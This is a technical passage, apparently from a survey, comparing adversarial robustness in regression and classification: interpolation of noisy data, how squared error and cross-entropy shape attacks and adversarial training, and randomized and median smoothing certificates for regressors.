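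Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove that every method that fits noisy data exactly has this weakness. Its best attainable error under attack contains an extra term,

$$\int \mathbb{E}\max_{i\,:\,\|X_i - x\| \le r} \xi_i^2 \; dx$$

where $\xi_i$ is the noise in the target of training example $i$. For each input $x$, the term takes the largest squared noise among the training examples within the attacker's reach, then averages over all inputs.

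Once the attacker can usually reach at least one training example, the error stops shrinking as the data grows. With two features and 10,000 examples, this happens at an attack size of about 0.01, again ignoring constants. If the attack is somewhat larger, the error increases without limit as the data grows, and a model that always predicts zero does better. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. It happens because more training examples give the attacker more noisy points to choose from.

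In a simulation with one curve and an attack size of 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 examples reduced the adversarial error of a smooth local regression from 0.191 to 0.121. The same increase raised the adversarial error of a method that fits every example exactly from 1.233 to 2.246.

Testing on clean inputs may not reveal the problem, because some methods that fit the training data exactly still achieve the best possible convergence rate on clean inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* describes an extreme case in which a model's average clean error shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows, but its adversarial error becomes infinite after a finite training time.

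To see whether this happens with real data, Peng and Yang trained a neural network to predict fuel economy in miles per gallon on Auto MPG, a dataset of 392 cars. For each of 100 random splits, they trained on 300 cars and tested on the other 92. The network had three hidden layers and trained for up to 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. In one version, the network's only inputs were weight and horsepower, both scaled from 0 to 1, and the attacker could change each by up to 0.1.

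Between epoch 30 and epoch 1,000, the median squared error on clean inputs rose 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Under attack it more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042, although the last figure has a stated uncertainty of 1.213. The clean error was lowest at epoch 30 and the adversarial error at epoch 20, so choosing the stopping point by clean error meant training slightly too long for robustness. When the network used all the predictors, both errors were lower and the adversarial error grew less. Peng and Yang's theory predicts slower growth with more features, because the training examples are then further apart.

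If the labels contain no noise, a model can fit its training data exactly and still withstand every permitted attack, as Yang and colleagues' score for separated classes does. Fitting a mislabelled image would create the same kind of weak point as the house that sold for 8. But regression targets normally contain some noise, so a model that fits them exactly usually has many such points.

### When classes overlap

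The contrast with classifiers is less sharp if the classes aren't separated. Two patients with the same measurements may have different diagnoses, and then no classifier is right about both. For this case, *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) bounds how far a classifier's error rate under attack exceeds the best possible error rate on clean inputs. This excess is always between half the sum and the whole sum of two quantities: the classifier's excess error on clean inputs, and the probability that an input lies within the attacker's reach of a point with a different predicted label.

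Part of this error is unavoidable even if the probability of each label is known for every input. Suppose the more likely label alternates over short stretches of inputs. A classifier can return one label throughout and be wrong on some stretches, or it can follow the alternation and leave inputs near every boundary open to attack. So classifiers can have unavoidable adversarial error too, and the zero error in the earlier comparison depends on the classes being separated.

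The two tasks still differ in which inputs are vulnerable. Suppose $x$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a classifier decides whether $10x$ is above 5. An attacker who can move $x$ by 0.1 can change the label only between 0.4 and 0.6, so 20% of inputs are vulnerable. The same attacker can cause an error of 1 at every input in a regressor that predicts $10x$ perfectly.

Zhang and colleagues also find that the best classifier under attack needs more smoothing than the best regressor. Both methods they compare fit a function locally, over neighbourhoods of some width. When the attack dominates, the best width is of order $r^{1/(\beta+1)}$ for classification and of order $r$ for regression. If $\beta = 1$ and $r = 0.01$, the widths are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. In this example, a width chosen to protect a classifier would be ten times too wide for a regressor and would blur real differences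 in the target. This is a theoretical reason not to copy a defence's settings from one task to the other.

The assumption about clean error can also fail when classes overlap. Zhang and colleagues give a one-feature example in which the best error rate under attack shrinks as $n^{-3/8}$, but a classifier that keeps the best rate on clean inputs can only reach $n^{-1/3}$ under attack. With a million examples, the second figure is about 1.8 times the first, again ignoring constants.

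### When the true value changes too

When the attacker has changed the object itself, the prediction should be compared with the true value at the altered input, and the unavoidable error disappears. When the attacker has only falsified the data, the error remains because different originals can produce the same false data.

Even where the true value does change, an ordinary accurate model may not be robust. In their work on average errors, Peng and Yang split the error into two parts, using the inequality

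$$|\hat f(x') - f(x)| \;\le\; |\hat f(x') - f(x')| + |f(x') - f(x)|$$

Changing the reference value removes $|f(x') - f(x)|$, the variation of the true function, but not the model's own error at $x'$. The attacker can choose the $x'$ within reach where that error is largest. A low average error does not prevent this. Peng and Yang describe a model that is badly wrong only at isolated points, which have no effect on the average clean error but are so closely spaced that an attacker can reach one from any input. Noisy training points can cause the same problem in practice when a model fits them exactly.

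### How much of the error is unavoidable

The unavoidable error may be small compared with the errors that attacks cause. Peng and Yang's 2026 simulations allow a rough comparison. In one, the true function is $x^3 - x$, for inputs from $-2$ to 2, and the attack size is 0.05. A model that returned the true value at every input would have an average squared error under attack of about 0.06. After training on 80 examples, the smooth local regression had an error of 0.158, the method that fits exactly had 0.827, and an exactly fitted neural network had 2.639, though the network's error varied widely between runs. Most of the error in the last two cases was avoidable.

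The Auto MPG experiment supports a similar conclusion. The relationship between weight, horsepower and fuel economy did not change between epochs 30 and 1,000, so the rise in error from 1.313 to 3.042 must have come from the network. Stopping training earlier would therefore have avoided more than half of the final error.

How much of the error is unavoidable depends on which inputs the attacker can change. Peng and Yang give the example of the function $\sqrt{x_1} + 0.1x_2 - 0.5$. If the attacker can change only $x_2$, by up to 0.1, the unavoidable error is 0.01. If they can change only $x_1$ by the same amount, it is 0.22, because the square root rises steeply near zero. An imperceptible change to the pixels of a road scene is more like the first case, since the correct steering angle hardly depends on it. A large steering error after such a change comes almost entirely from the model,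 and a defence could in principle remove it. When a model predicts house prices from a table in which every column affects the price, much more of the error may be unavoidable.

### Which regressors can learn to be robust

Some theory does favour transfer. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions*, Attias and Hanneke (2022) ask when a learning algorithm can get close to the most robust function in a given class, such as the functions a particular network can represent. Their answer uses the fat-shattering dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. At scale $\gamma$, it is the largest number of inputs to which we can assign levels so that, for every way of choosing "above" or "below" at each input, some function in the class is on the chosen side of every level by at least $\gamma$.

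If this dimension is finite at every scale, an algorithm can learn the class robustly from a limited number of examples. This holds for any perturbation set, even one that allows large changes. Earlier work proved a similar result for two-label classifiers using the VC dimension, the corresponding measure of flexibility for labels.

The regression proof needed new techniques, however. The classification proof uses boosting, which trains a series of weak models and gives more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. This works because a classifier's mistakes fall on particular examples. A regressor can spread a moderate error evenly over all the examples, in which case reweighting doesn't help. Attias and Hanneke solve this by letting the acceptable error differ from one example to another.

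Regression is easier in one respect. Some classes of classifiers can be learned robustly only if the algorithm may return a function from outside the class. Attias and Hanneke show that this is unnecessary for regression when the class is convex, meaning that averaging functions in the class gives another function in the class. Their algorithm trains several functions and averages them, so the result stays in the class.

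They also prove a version for users with a fixed tolerance, which counts an error only if the attacker can push the prediction at least $\eta$ away from the recorded target. The algorithm needs a slightly looser tolerance, $\eta + \beta$, where $\beta$ is a small allowance the user chooses in advance. Its share of failures at that tolerance is close to the share that the best function in the class has at $\eta$.

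All these guarantees are relative to the best function in the class, with error measured against the original target. If the true value is $10x$ and the attacker can move $x$ by 0.1, even the best function is wrong by 1 under attack, and an algorithm that satisfies the guarantee may be wrong by slightly more.

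## How cross-entropy and squared error respond to the same attack

Researchers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy and regressors with squared error. This difference changes both the attack and the defence, because FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the loss, and adversarial training minimises the loss on the inputs these attacks produce.

### The two losses and their gradients

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct label. Suppose the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, and a model with score $f$ gives the label $+1$ the probability $1/(1+e^{-f})$. Cross-entropy is then the logistic loss:

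$$L_{\text{log}} = \log(1 + e^{-yf}), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{log}}}{\partial f} = -\frac{y}{1+e^{yf}}$$

For a regressor with prediction $f$ and target $y$, the squared error and its gradient are

$$L_{\text{sq}} = (f-y)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{sq}}}{\partial f} = 2(f-y)$$

The table compares them when the correct answer is 1, as a label or as a target.

| Output $f$ | Logistic loss | Its gradient | Squared error | Its gradient |
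|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | −0.993 | 36 | −12 |
| 0 | 0.693 | −0.5 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.313 | −0.269 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.007 | 16 | 8 |

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the model's output never exceeds 1 in size, and it approaches zero as the model becomes confident of the correct label. With more than two labels, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to each score still lies between −1 and 1. The squared-error gradient is zero only when the prediction equals the target, and it grows without limit as the prediction moves away in either direction. If the target is 1, an output of 5 is an excellent score for a classifier but an error of 4 for a regressor.

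In training, these gradients determine how much each example counts. With squared error, an example whose residual (the prediction minus the target) is 10 counts a hundred times as much as one whose residual is 0.1, whereas with the logistic loss, even the worst misclassified example counts at most twice as much as one exactly on the boundary. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) makes the same comparison for the hinge loss, another common classification loss. The hinge loss gives each training point a weight between 0 and 1, while squared error weights the point by its residual.

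Attacks enlarge residuals, so squared error gives attacked examples extra weight during adversarial training. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) presents this as an advantage for classifiers, because training then focuses on the adversarial examples. In regression, however, a large residual may come from noise in the target, and squared error gives this noise extra weight too. Losses that grow more slowly for large residuals, such as the pseudo-Huber loss, reduce this extra weight.

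### Attacks that start from a correct prediction

By the chain rule, the gradient that an attacker follows is the product of two parts:

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\,\nabla_x f$$

If the model has one output, $\partial L/\partial f$ is a single number. FGSM keeps only the signs of the input gradient, so the loss determines only whether the attack pushes the output up or down.

*On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) derives the best $L_\infty$ attack for the simplest linear models. For logistic regression, the attack's direction depends on the label and the sign of the weight, because the attacker always lowers the score of the correct label. For linear regression, it depends on the signs of the weight and the residual, because the attacker raises a prediction that is already too high and lowers one that is too low.

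If the residual is zero, the gradient of the squared error gives no direction. For example, the model $2a - b$ predicts 1 at $a = b = 1$. If the true value is also 1, the gradient is $2(1-1)\times(2,-1) = (0,0)$, so FGSM returns the original input. The measured adversarial error is 0, although an attacker who can change each input by 0.1 can cause an error of 0.3. PGD fails in the same way if it starts at the clean input, since every step is zero.

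Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, ran into this problem with image colorization, in which a model adds colour to grey-scale photographs. The attacker doesn't know the true colours, so the natural substitute is the model's own clean prediction, but this makes the residual zero and the gradient useless. The same happens in any evaluation that measures deviation from the clean prediction, because the residual starts at zero.

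An exact zero is rare when the reference is the recorded target, as in Nguyen and Raff's attacks. But an almost correct prediction can still send the attack in the wrong direction. Suppose a model predicts 1.001 for a target of 1, and a permitted change to the input could raise the prediction to 1.1 or lower it to 0.5. Since the prediction is slightly too high, FGSM changes the input to raise it further. This produces an error of at most 0.1, whereas lowering the prediction could produce an error of 0.5.

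Balda and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a random point in the perturbation set, as PGD often does. In the $2a - b$ example, the attacker might start at $a = 1.02$, $b = 0.97$, where the prediction is 1.07. The residual is now positive, so the attack raises $a$ and lowers $b$ until the prediction reaches 1.3.

A random start can also send the attack in the wrong direction. If the true value is 1.2 instead of 1, the worst attack lowers the prediction and causes an error of 0.5. But about one random start in sixteen gives a prediction above 1.2, and from there the attack raises the prediction and produces an error of only 0.1. Using several random starts makes this unlikely to affect the final result, provided the evaluator keeps the largest error.

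A more direct remedy for a model with one output is to run two attacks, one maximising $f$ and one minimising it, and keep the larger error. These attacks follow $\nabla_x f$, which doesn't depend on the residual. They also show how far the prediction can move in each direction, which is useful when only overestimates or only underestimates do harm.

A vector output, such as the colours of every pixel, can move in many directions. Balda and colleagues approximate the model by its Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input, and look for the input change that moves the output furthest. If the $L_2$ size of the input change is limited, the solution is the input direction to which the output is most sensitive, with either a plus or a minus sign. Both signs move the output equally far in the approximation, but the real model may respond more to one, so it makes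 sense to try both.

Under an $L_\infty$ limit, finding the exact solution for a vector output is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known), so Balda and colleagues use a fast approximation. Storing the Jacobian can also be impractical, since it would have around 800 billion entries for a network that reproduces colour images of 680 by 480 pixels. Balda and colleagues therefore also use attacks that start from a random point and need only the gradient of the loss.

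Classifiers have a similar problem when they are confident. At a score of 200 for the correct label, the logistic gradient is about $10^{-87}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, which is how defensive distillation appeared to stop FGSM. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) recommends reporting the gradient's size alongside attack results, because a low attack success rate can give a false sense of security when the gradient is small.

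*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) explains that cross-entropy is hard to optimise when a network's scores differ greatly. It suggests attacking the margin instead, which is the difference between the correct label's score and the highest other score. The margin doesn't flatten as the model becomes more confident. Like the separate upward and downward attacks on a regressor, a margin attack uses the gradient of the model's output directly, so the loss doesn't weaken it.

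Cross-entropy hides vulnerability on inputs the model classifies confidently, while squared error hides it on inputs the model predicts accurately, so a procedure that avoids the problem for classifiers may not avoid it for regressors. For example, replacing cross-entropy with squared error in existing attack code introduces the zero-residual problem unless the attack has a random start or pushes the output in both directions.

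### The worst case for a linear model

The exact formula for a linear model's largest error under an $L_\infty$ limit extends to other norms and to both losses. The general version uses the dual norm of the weights, which is the largest change in output that an input change of size 1 can cause:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} w\cdot\delta$$

If the attack has an $L_\infty$ limit, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. For an $L_2$ limit, it is the length of the weight vector, and for an $L_1$ limit, it is the largest absolute weight. For the weights $(2,-1)$, the three dual norms are 3, about 2.24 and 2.

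The worst-case losses follow in three steps.

1. The output at the altered input is $w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta$. With attacks up to size $\varepsilon$, the second term can take any value from $-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ to $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$.
2. Both losses are convex functions of the output, meaning that they curve upwards, so the highest loss is at one end of this range.
3. For squared error, it is the end further from the target. For the logistic loss, it is the end at which the score favours the wrong label most, or the correct label least.

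This gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L_{\text{sq}} = \big(|y - w\cdot x| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2$$

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L_{\text{log}} = \log\big(1 + \exp(-y\,w\cdot x + \varepsilon\|w\|_*)\big)$$

Ribeiro and colleagues prove a general version for convex losses that includes both formulas. With an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1, the term $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ is 0.3 for $2a - b$. The table shows the values of the formulas at $a = b = 1$, with the original weights and with the weights multiplied by ten.

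| Model and correct answer | Clean loss | Worst loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| $2a - b$, label +1, logistic loss | 0.313 | 0.403 |
| $2a - b$, target 1, squared error | 0 | 0.09 |
| $2a - b$, target 2, squared error | 1 | 1.69 |
| $20a - 10b$, label +1, logistic loss | 0.00005 | 0.0009 |
| $20a - 10b$, target 10, squared error | 0 | 9 |

In the first two rows, both losses happen to rise by 0.09. When the target is 2, squared error rises by 0.69, even though the attack moves the output by the same 0.3. The extra 0.6 is twice the residual times the movement (2 × 1 × 0.3). An attack therefore raises squared error most where the model was already wrong. The rise in average squared error depends on both the model's sensitivity and its clean error, so two equally sensitive models can show very different rises.

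If we multiply the weights by ten, the attack adds less than 0.001 to the logistic loss instead of 0.09, but it adds 9 to the squared error instead of 0.09. If a linear classifier keeps every training example on the correct side of the boundary under attack, larger weights can bring its adversarial loss as close to zero as we like. With squared error, the term $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ adds to the loss even when the fit is perfect. Training can reduce this term only by shrinking the weights, which may worsen the fit.

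Goodfellow and colleagues noticed the fading term in logistic regression and considered it an advantage. They compared adversarial training with $L^1$ weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of absolute weights to the loss and so keeps penalising the weights however confident the model is. In their experiments on handwritten digits, adversarial training worked well with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, but a weight-decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left the network with more than 5% error on its training data.

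*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) disputes this preference. It argues that a penalty that doesn't fade isn't a drawback if its strength is well chosen, and that adversarial training enlarges the margin between classes at the risk of overfitting. It also points out that Goodfellow and colleagues reported no weight-decay experiments on the logistic regression they analysed. Whichever view is right for classifiers, the supposed advantage doesn't exist for linear regression with squared error, where the penalty never fades.

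### Adversarial training as regularization in linear regression

The formula for squared error under attack resembles two standard methods of regularization, which discourages a model from fitting noise. Ridge regression adds $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ to the average squared error, and lasso adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adversarial training instead adds its penalty to the absolute value of the residual before squaring. Ribeiro and colleagues examine the effects of this difference.

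Their main result concerns models with more features than training examples, where many different weights fit the data exactly. Suppose the only training example is $a = b = 1$ with target 1. The model $2a - b$ fits it, and so do $a$ alone and the average of $a$ and $b$. The absolute weights add up to 3 in the first model and 1 in the other two, so an $L_\infty$ attack of size 0.1 causes a squared error of 0.09 in the first and only 0.01 in the others. Adversarial training yields one of the models with the smaller sum. If the true relationship is $2a - b$, that model will be wrong at other inputs, and there is no way to detect this from one training example.

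Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training selects the exact fit with the smallest dual norm for every attack size up to a threshold. In the example with one data point, the threshold is 1, so training with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ gives a prediction of exactly 1, while lasso with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives 0.75. Lasso and ridge approach the smallest exact fit only as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, whereas adversarial training switches to it abruptly at the threshold.

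For large enough attacks the best weights are all zero, so the model ignores its inputs. In the example this happens abruptly, once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) reports a similar collapse with real data on 442 diabetes patients. All ten weights fell to zero once the $L_2$ attack size reached about 0.3, while the weights from ridge regression shrank gradually.

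Between these extremes, $L_\infty$ adversarial training behaves much like lasso and sets many weights to zero, while $L_2$ adversarial training behaves much like ridge regression. On the diabetes data, the weights from $L_\infty$ training and from lasso were almost indistinguishable. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the solutions are the same for a suitable $\lambda$ when the targets are positive, the inputs have mean zero and the weights are small enough.

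Small attack sizes therefore don't stop a linear model with many features from fitting noise exactly. Peng and Yang proved that exact fits to noisy data are harmful under attack, but their result is for flexible regressions in which the number of training examples grows and the number of features stays fixed. With more features than examples, the exact fit of smallest norm can be fairly robust. Ribeiro and colleagues bound how much an attack can raise this fit's root-mean-square error. The bound is proportional to the attack size divided by the threshold, so a higher threshold tightens it. In all their examples, the threshold grew relative to the typical size of the inputs as they added features.

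This guarantee assumes that training and testing use the same norm. If the model has the smallest $L_2$ norm and the attacker has an $L_\infty$ limit, the corresponding bound worsens in proportion to the square root of the number of features.

Adversarial training also has a practical advantage over lasso on clean data. To guarantee a good fit, lasso's penalty strength must be proportional to the noise in the targets, which the user usually doesn't know. The right attack size for adversarial training doesn't depend on the noise level. Because the penalty is inside the square, its effect grows with the residual, and doubling the noise doubles the typical residual. Ribeiro and colleagues can therefore choose an attack size proportional to $\sqrt{(\log p)/n}$, where $p$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of examples.

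An attack size chosen in this way improves clean predictions but may not protect against a real attacker. The chosen size shrinks as the training set grows, while the attacker's limit stays the same. Ribeiro and colleagues found that even when the aim was robustness, training with the attack size used in the test didn't always give the lowest error.

These results are for linear models, but *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren et al., 2025) extends the formula to kernel regression, which fits a linear model to a fixed nonlinear transformation of the inputs. If the attacker changes the transformed features instead of the inputs, the worst-case loss keeps the same form, with a norm of the whole function in place of the norm of the weights. This loss is also an upper bound on the loss from a corresponding set of input changes, so minimising it limits the damage from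 attacks on the inputs. The formula doesn't apply directly to neural networks, which learn their transformation during training.

### Changing the loss but not the task

Regressors differ from classifiers in their training loss and in how users judge their output. We can find out which matters more by changing one and keeping the other fixed.

Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, study linear models with many more features than training examples. They prove that with enough features, training on labels with squared error gives the same model as a support vector machine, a classifier that minimises the hinge loss, so the choice of training loss makes no difference. Yet the same kind of model can classify new inputs well while its squared error is hardly lower than that of always predicting zero.

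A model that returns one tenth of the true value gets every sign right, so it classifies perfectly, but its squared error is 81% of the error from always predicting zero. Muthukumar and colleagues analyse only clean error, but their result shows that good classification doesn't imply good regression, even when the model and its training are identical.

Squared error also works well for training classifiers. In *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (2020), it matched or exceeded cross-entropy's accuracy on 22 of 28 classification tasks. Other researchers have tested whether squared error makes classifiers more robust.

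Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, trained three versions of an image classifier. One used cross-entropy, and another used squared error with the usual targets, 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. The third used squared error with a random codeword of 128 numbers as each label's target, and predicted the label whose codeword was nearest to the output. On clean CIFAR-10 images, all three were about 93% accurate. Under a 40-step PGD attack of size 0.1, accuracy was 4% with cross-entropy, 61% with squared error and the usual targets, and 84% with squared error and codewords.

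However, other attacks of the same size lowered the codeword model's accuracy further, to 60% with FGSM and 39% with the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM ten times with larger steps than the PGD attack. PGD's forty steps should do at least as much damage as FGSM's one, so the 84% accuracy under PGD must be partly due to the attack failing to find harmful perturbations that exist. The model's real accuracy under attacks of this size can't be above 39%, and may be much lower.

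Saito and Roy also report that networks trained with squared error had smaller upper bounds on their Lipschitz constants. But a smaller constant alone doesn't make a classifier more robust, as Béthune and colleagues show with their rescaling argument. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class's score grows, while squared error keeps outputs near fixed targets, so part of the difference in bounds may come from the scale of the outputs.

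Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, made a cleaner comparison by training the same networks with cross-entropy and with squared error. The squared-error networks used label codes spaced as far apart as possible on a sphere. They tested both with 100-step PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 2/255 of its range.

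| Network | Test | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean images | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 8.8% | 30.5% |
| ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Wide ResNet | Clean images | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| Wide ResNet | PGD | 1.0% | 37.5% |
| Wide ResNet | AutoAttack | 0.3% | 5.4% |

Training with squared error instead of cross-entropy mainly made the networks harder for PGD to attack. Most of the large apparent gain in robustness under PGD disappears under AutoAttack, which reduced the accuracy of all these networks to zero at a perturbation size of 8/255.

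Squared error kept a smaller advantage after adversarial training. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, ResNet-18 was 37.1% accurate with cross-entropy and 40.5% with squared error when training used three PGD steps. With seven steps, the figures were 41.9% and 44.8%. The loss may not explain the whole gain of about three points, because Hu and colleagues also used a different attack to train the squared-error networks.

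Maximising squared error often doesn't change a classifier's label, so a different attack was needed. If the output equals the code for the correct label, an attacker can raise the squared error by doubling the output, but this only makes the classifier more confident. The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the model $2a - b$. If the target is 1, raising the output from 1 to 1.3 and lowering it to 0.7 both give a squared error of 0.09, so the two attacks are equally harmful to a regressor. For a classifier with the label $+1$, only lowering the output brings it closer to a mistake.

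Hu and colleagues therefore tried attacking the angle between the output and the correct code, which doubling leaves unchanged. This worked much better than maximising squared error. In most cases, though, the strongest version of PGD used a form of cross-entropy calculated from the network's outputs, which the network had never trained on. The best loss for an attack thus depends on what counts as an error in the task, and needn't be the loss used in training. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* similarly recommends examining the attack loss carefully whenever a defence changes the training loss.

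Defences that change the target codes have a similar history. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes a defence that gives each label an error-correcting code, a string of values that differs from every other label's string in many positions, so an attacker has to change many outputs to reach another label. The defence did well in its original tests, but PGD with a loss designed for the codes greatly reduced its robustness. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) tested such codes against adaptive attacks and found them more robust when separate networks compute the outputs independently and the codes are far apart.

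A regressor can't gain robustness from codes in this way. Labels such as "cat" and "dog" have no natural distance between them, so a designer can place their codes as far apart as the output space allows. But the predictions for a house worth £400,000 and one worth £401,000 should differ by £1,000, whichever loss the model trains on.

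## What a robustness certificate guarantees for a label and for a number

A robustness certificate covers every permitted perturbation, whereas a failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a stronger attack may succeed. For a classifier, the certificate gives a distance within which the label can't change, but for a regressor it must also give a limit on how far the prediction can move within that distance.

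### Smoothing a classifier

Randomized smoothing can certify a classifier of any size because it needs only the classifier's predictions, not its internal workings. Cohen and colleagues use the following procedure.

1. Make many copies of the input and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every component of each copy.
2. Run the classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
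3. Run it on another 100,000 copies, count how often that label appears, and calculate a lower confidence limit $p_A$ for its probability.
4. If $p_A$ is above one half, return the label with a certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If $p_B$ is an upper limit on the probability of any other label, the certified $L_2$ radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The procedure sets $p_B = 1 - p_A$, which simplifies the formula to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$.

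The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original input $x$ and one around the altered input $x + \delta$. If $\delta$ is small compared with the noise, the clouds mostly overlap, so the label frequencies can't differ much. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For that classifier, the probability of the top label falls from $p_A$ to

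$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$$

In the example, a perturbation of size 0.5 lowers the label's probability from 0.9 to 0.61 at worst, so the label keeps its majority. At size 0.64, the worst case is one half. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone.

Larger certified radii need more noise, which makes classification harder. On ImageNet, a classifier smoothed with $\sigma = 0.25$ was 67% accurate on clean images, and 49% of images were both correctly classified and certified at radius 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, the figures were 44% on clean images and 12% at radius 3. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the procedure can certify a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$ at the 99.9% confidence that Cohen and colleagues used.

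### From a vote to an average

A regressor might return 10.02, 9.97 and 10.01 for three noisy copies of an input, so there is no most common answer to return. One alternative is to return the average, $g(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+e)]$, where $e$ is the noise. Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024) point out in *RS-Reg* that a single extreme output can move an average a long way, whereas no minority of outputs can overturn a majority vote.

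Suppose a model outputs 10 for 99 noisy copies of an input and 1,000 for one. If an attack changes one of the 10s to 1,000, the average rises from 19.9 to 29.8. If the outputs were labels and the result were decided by vote, the same label would win by 99 to 1 before the attack and by 98 to 2 after it.

An average can have a certificate if the outputs are bounded. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, adapt a result for classifiers to a model whose outputs always lie between $l$ and $u$. They rescale the outputs to run from 0 to 1, so that the average behaves like the probability of a label. With $a = \Phi^{-1}\big(\frac{g(x)-l}{u-l}\big)$, the bound is

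$$l + (u-l)\,\Phi\Big(a - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big) \;\le\; g(x+\delta) \;\le\; l + (u-l)\,\Phi\Big(a + \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

Suppose the average is 50 and the perturbation has size $0.25\sigma$. If outputs can range from 0 to 100, the bound keeps the average between 40 and 60. If they can range from 0 to 1,000, the bound only keeps it between 29 and 82, even if every noisy copy gave an output close to 50. The bound is wider because it has to allow for extreme outputs that the model could produce but may never have. Chiang and colleagues therefore consider it too loose for regressors with a wide output range. When the range is infinite, it gives no limit.

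### Median smoothing

Chiang and colleagues replace the average with the median. Their certificate guarantees that any perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$ keeps the median between the $\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)$ quantiles of the noisy outputs at the original input. For $\epsilon = 0.25\sigma$, these are roughly the 40th and 60th percentiles.

The proof reuses the argument for classifiers.

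1. Take the 60th percentile of the noisy outputs at $x$ as a threshold, and label each output "below" or "above". This makes the regressor a two-label classifier.
2. At $x$, about 60% of noisy copies get the label "below". The formula for the worst classifier shows that a perturbation of size $0.25\sigma$ can reduce this to 50%, but no further.
3. At least half of the outputs at $x + \delta$ are therefore still below the threshold, and so is their median. The same argument with the 40th percentile gives the lower limit.

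If 1% of noisy copies give 1,000 and the rest give 10, the median is 10, and no perturbation smaller than $2.33\sigma$ can move it, because the upper percentile stays below the 99th. But the median is unstable when the outputs form two groups of similar size. If 55% of noisy copies give 10 and 45% give 90, the median is still 10, but the 60th percentile is 90, so a perturbation of $0.25\sigma$ might move the prediction from 10 to 90.

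Chiang and colleagues developed the method for object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image. They bound each of a box's four coordinates separately, then find which of the 16 combinations of highest and lowest values overlaps least with the true box. The box passes if even this overlap is above a chosen threshold. The threshold serves as the tolerance, expressed as overlap, a measure that matters for the task.

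Adding noise to an image can hide the details that a quality score depends on, so *FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) adds noise to the network's internal features instead. It converts the feature radius into a pixel radius using a linear approximation of the network, so the pixel radius is approximate.

### An acceptable range and a probability

In *RS-Reg*, the user chooses an acceptable range for the output and a probability $P$. If a noisy copy of the original input gives an acceptable output with probability at least $p_A$, then for every perturbation up to

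$$R = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(P)\big)$$

a noisy copy of the altered input gives one with probability at least $P$. With $p_A = 0.95$ and $P = 0.8$, the radius is about $0.80\sigma$. This is the classification argument again, with the two labels "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

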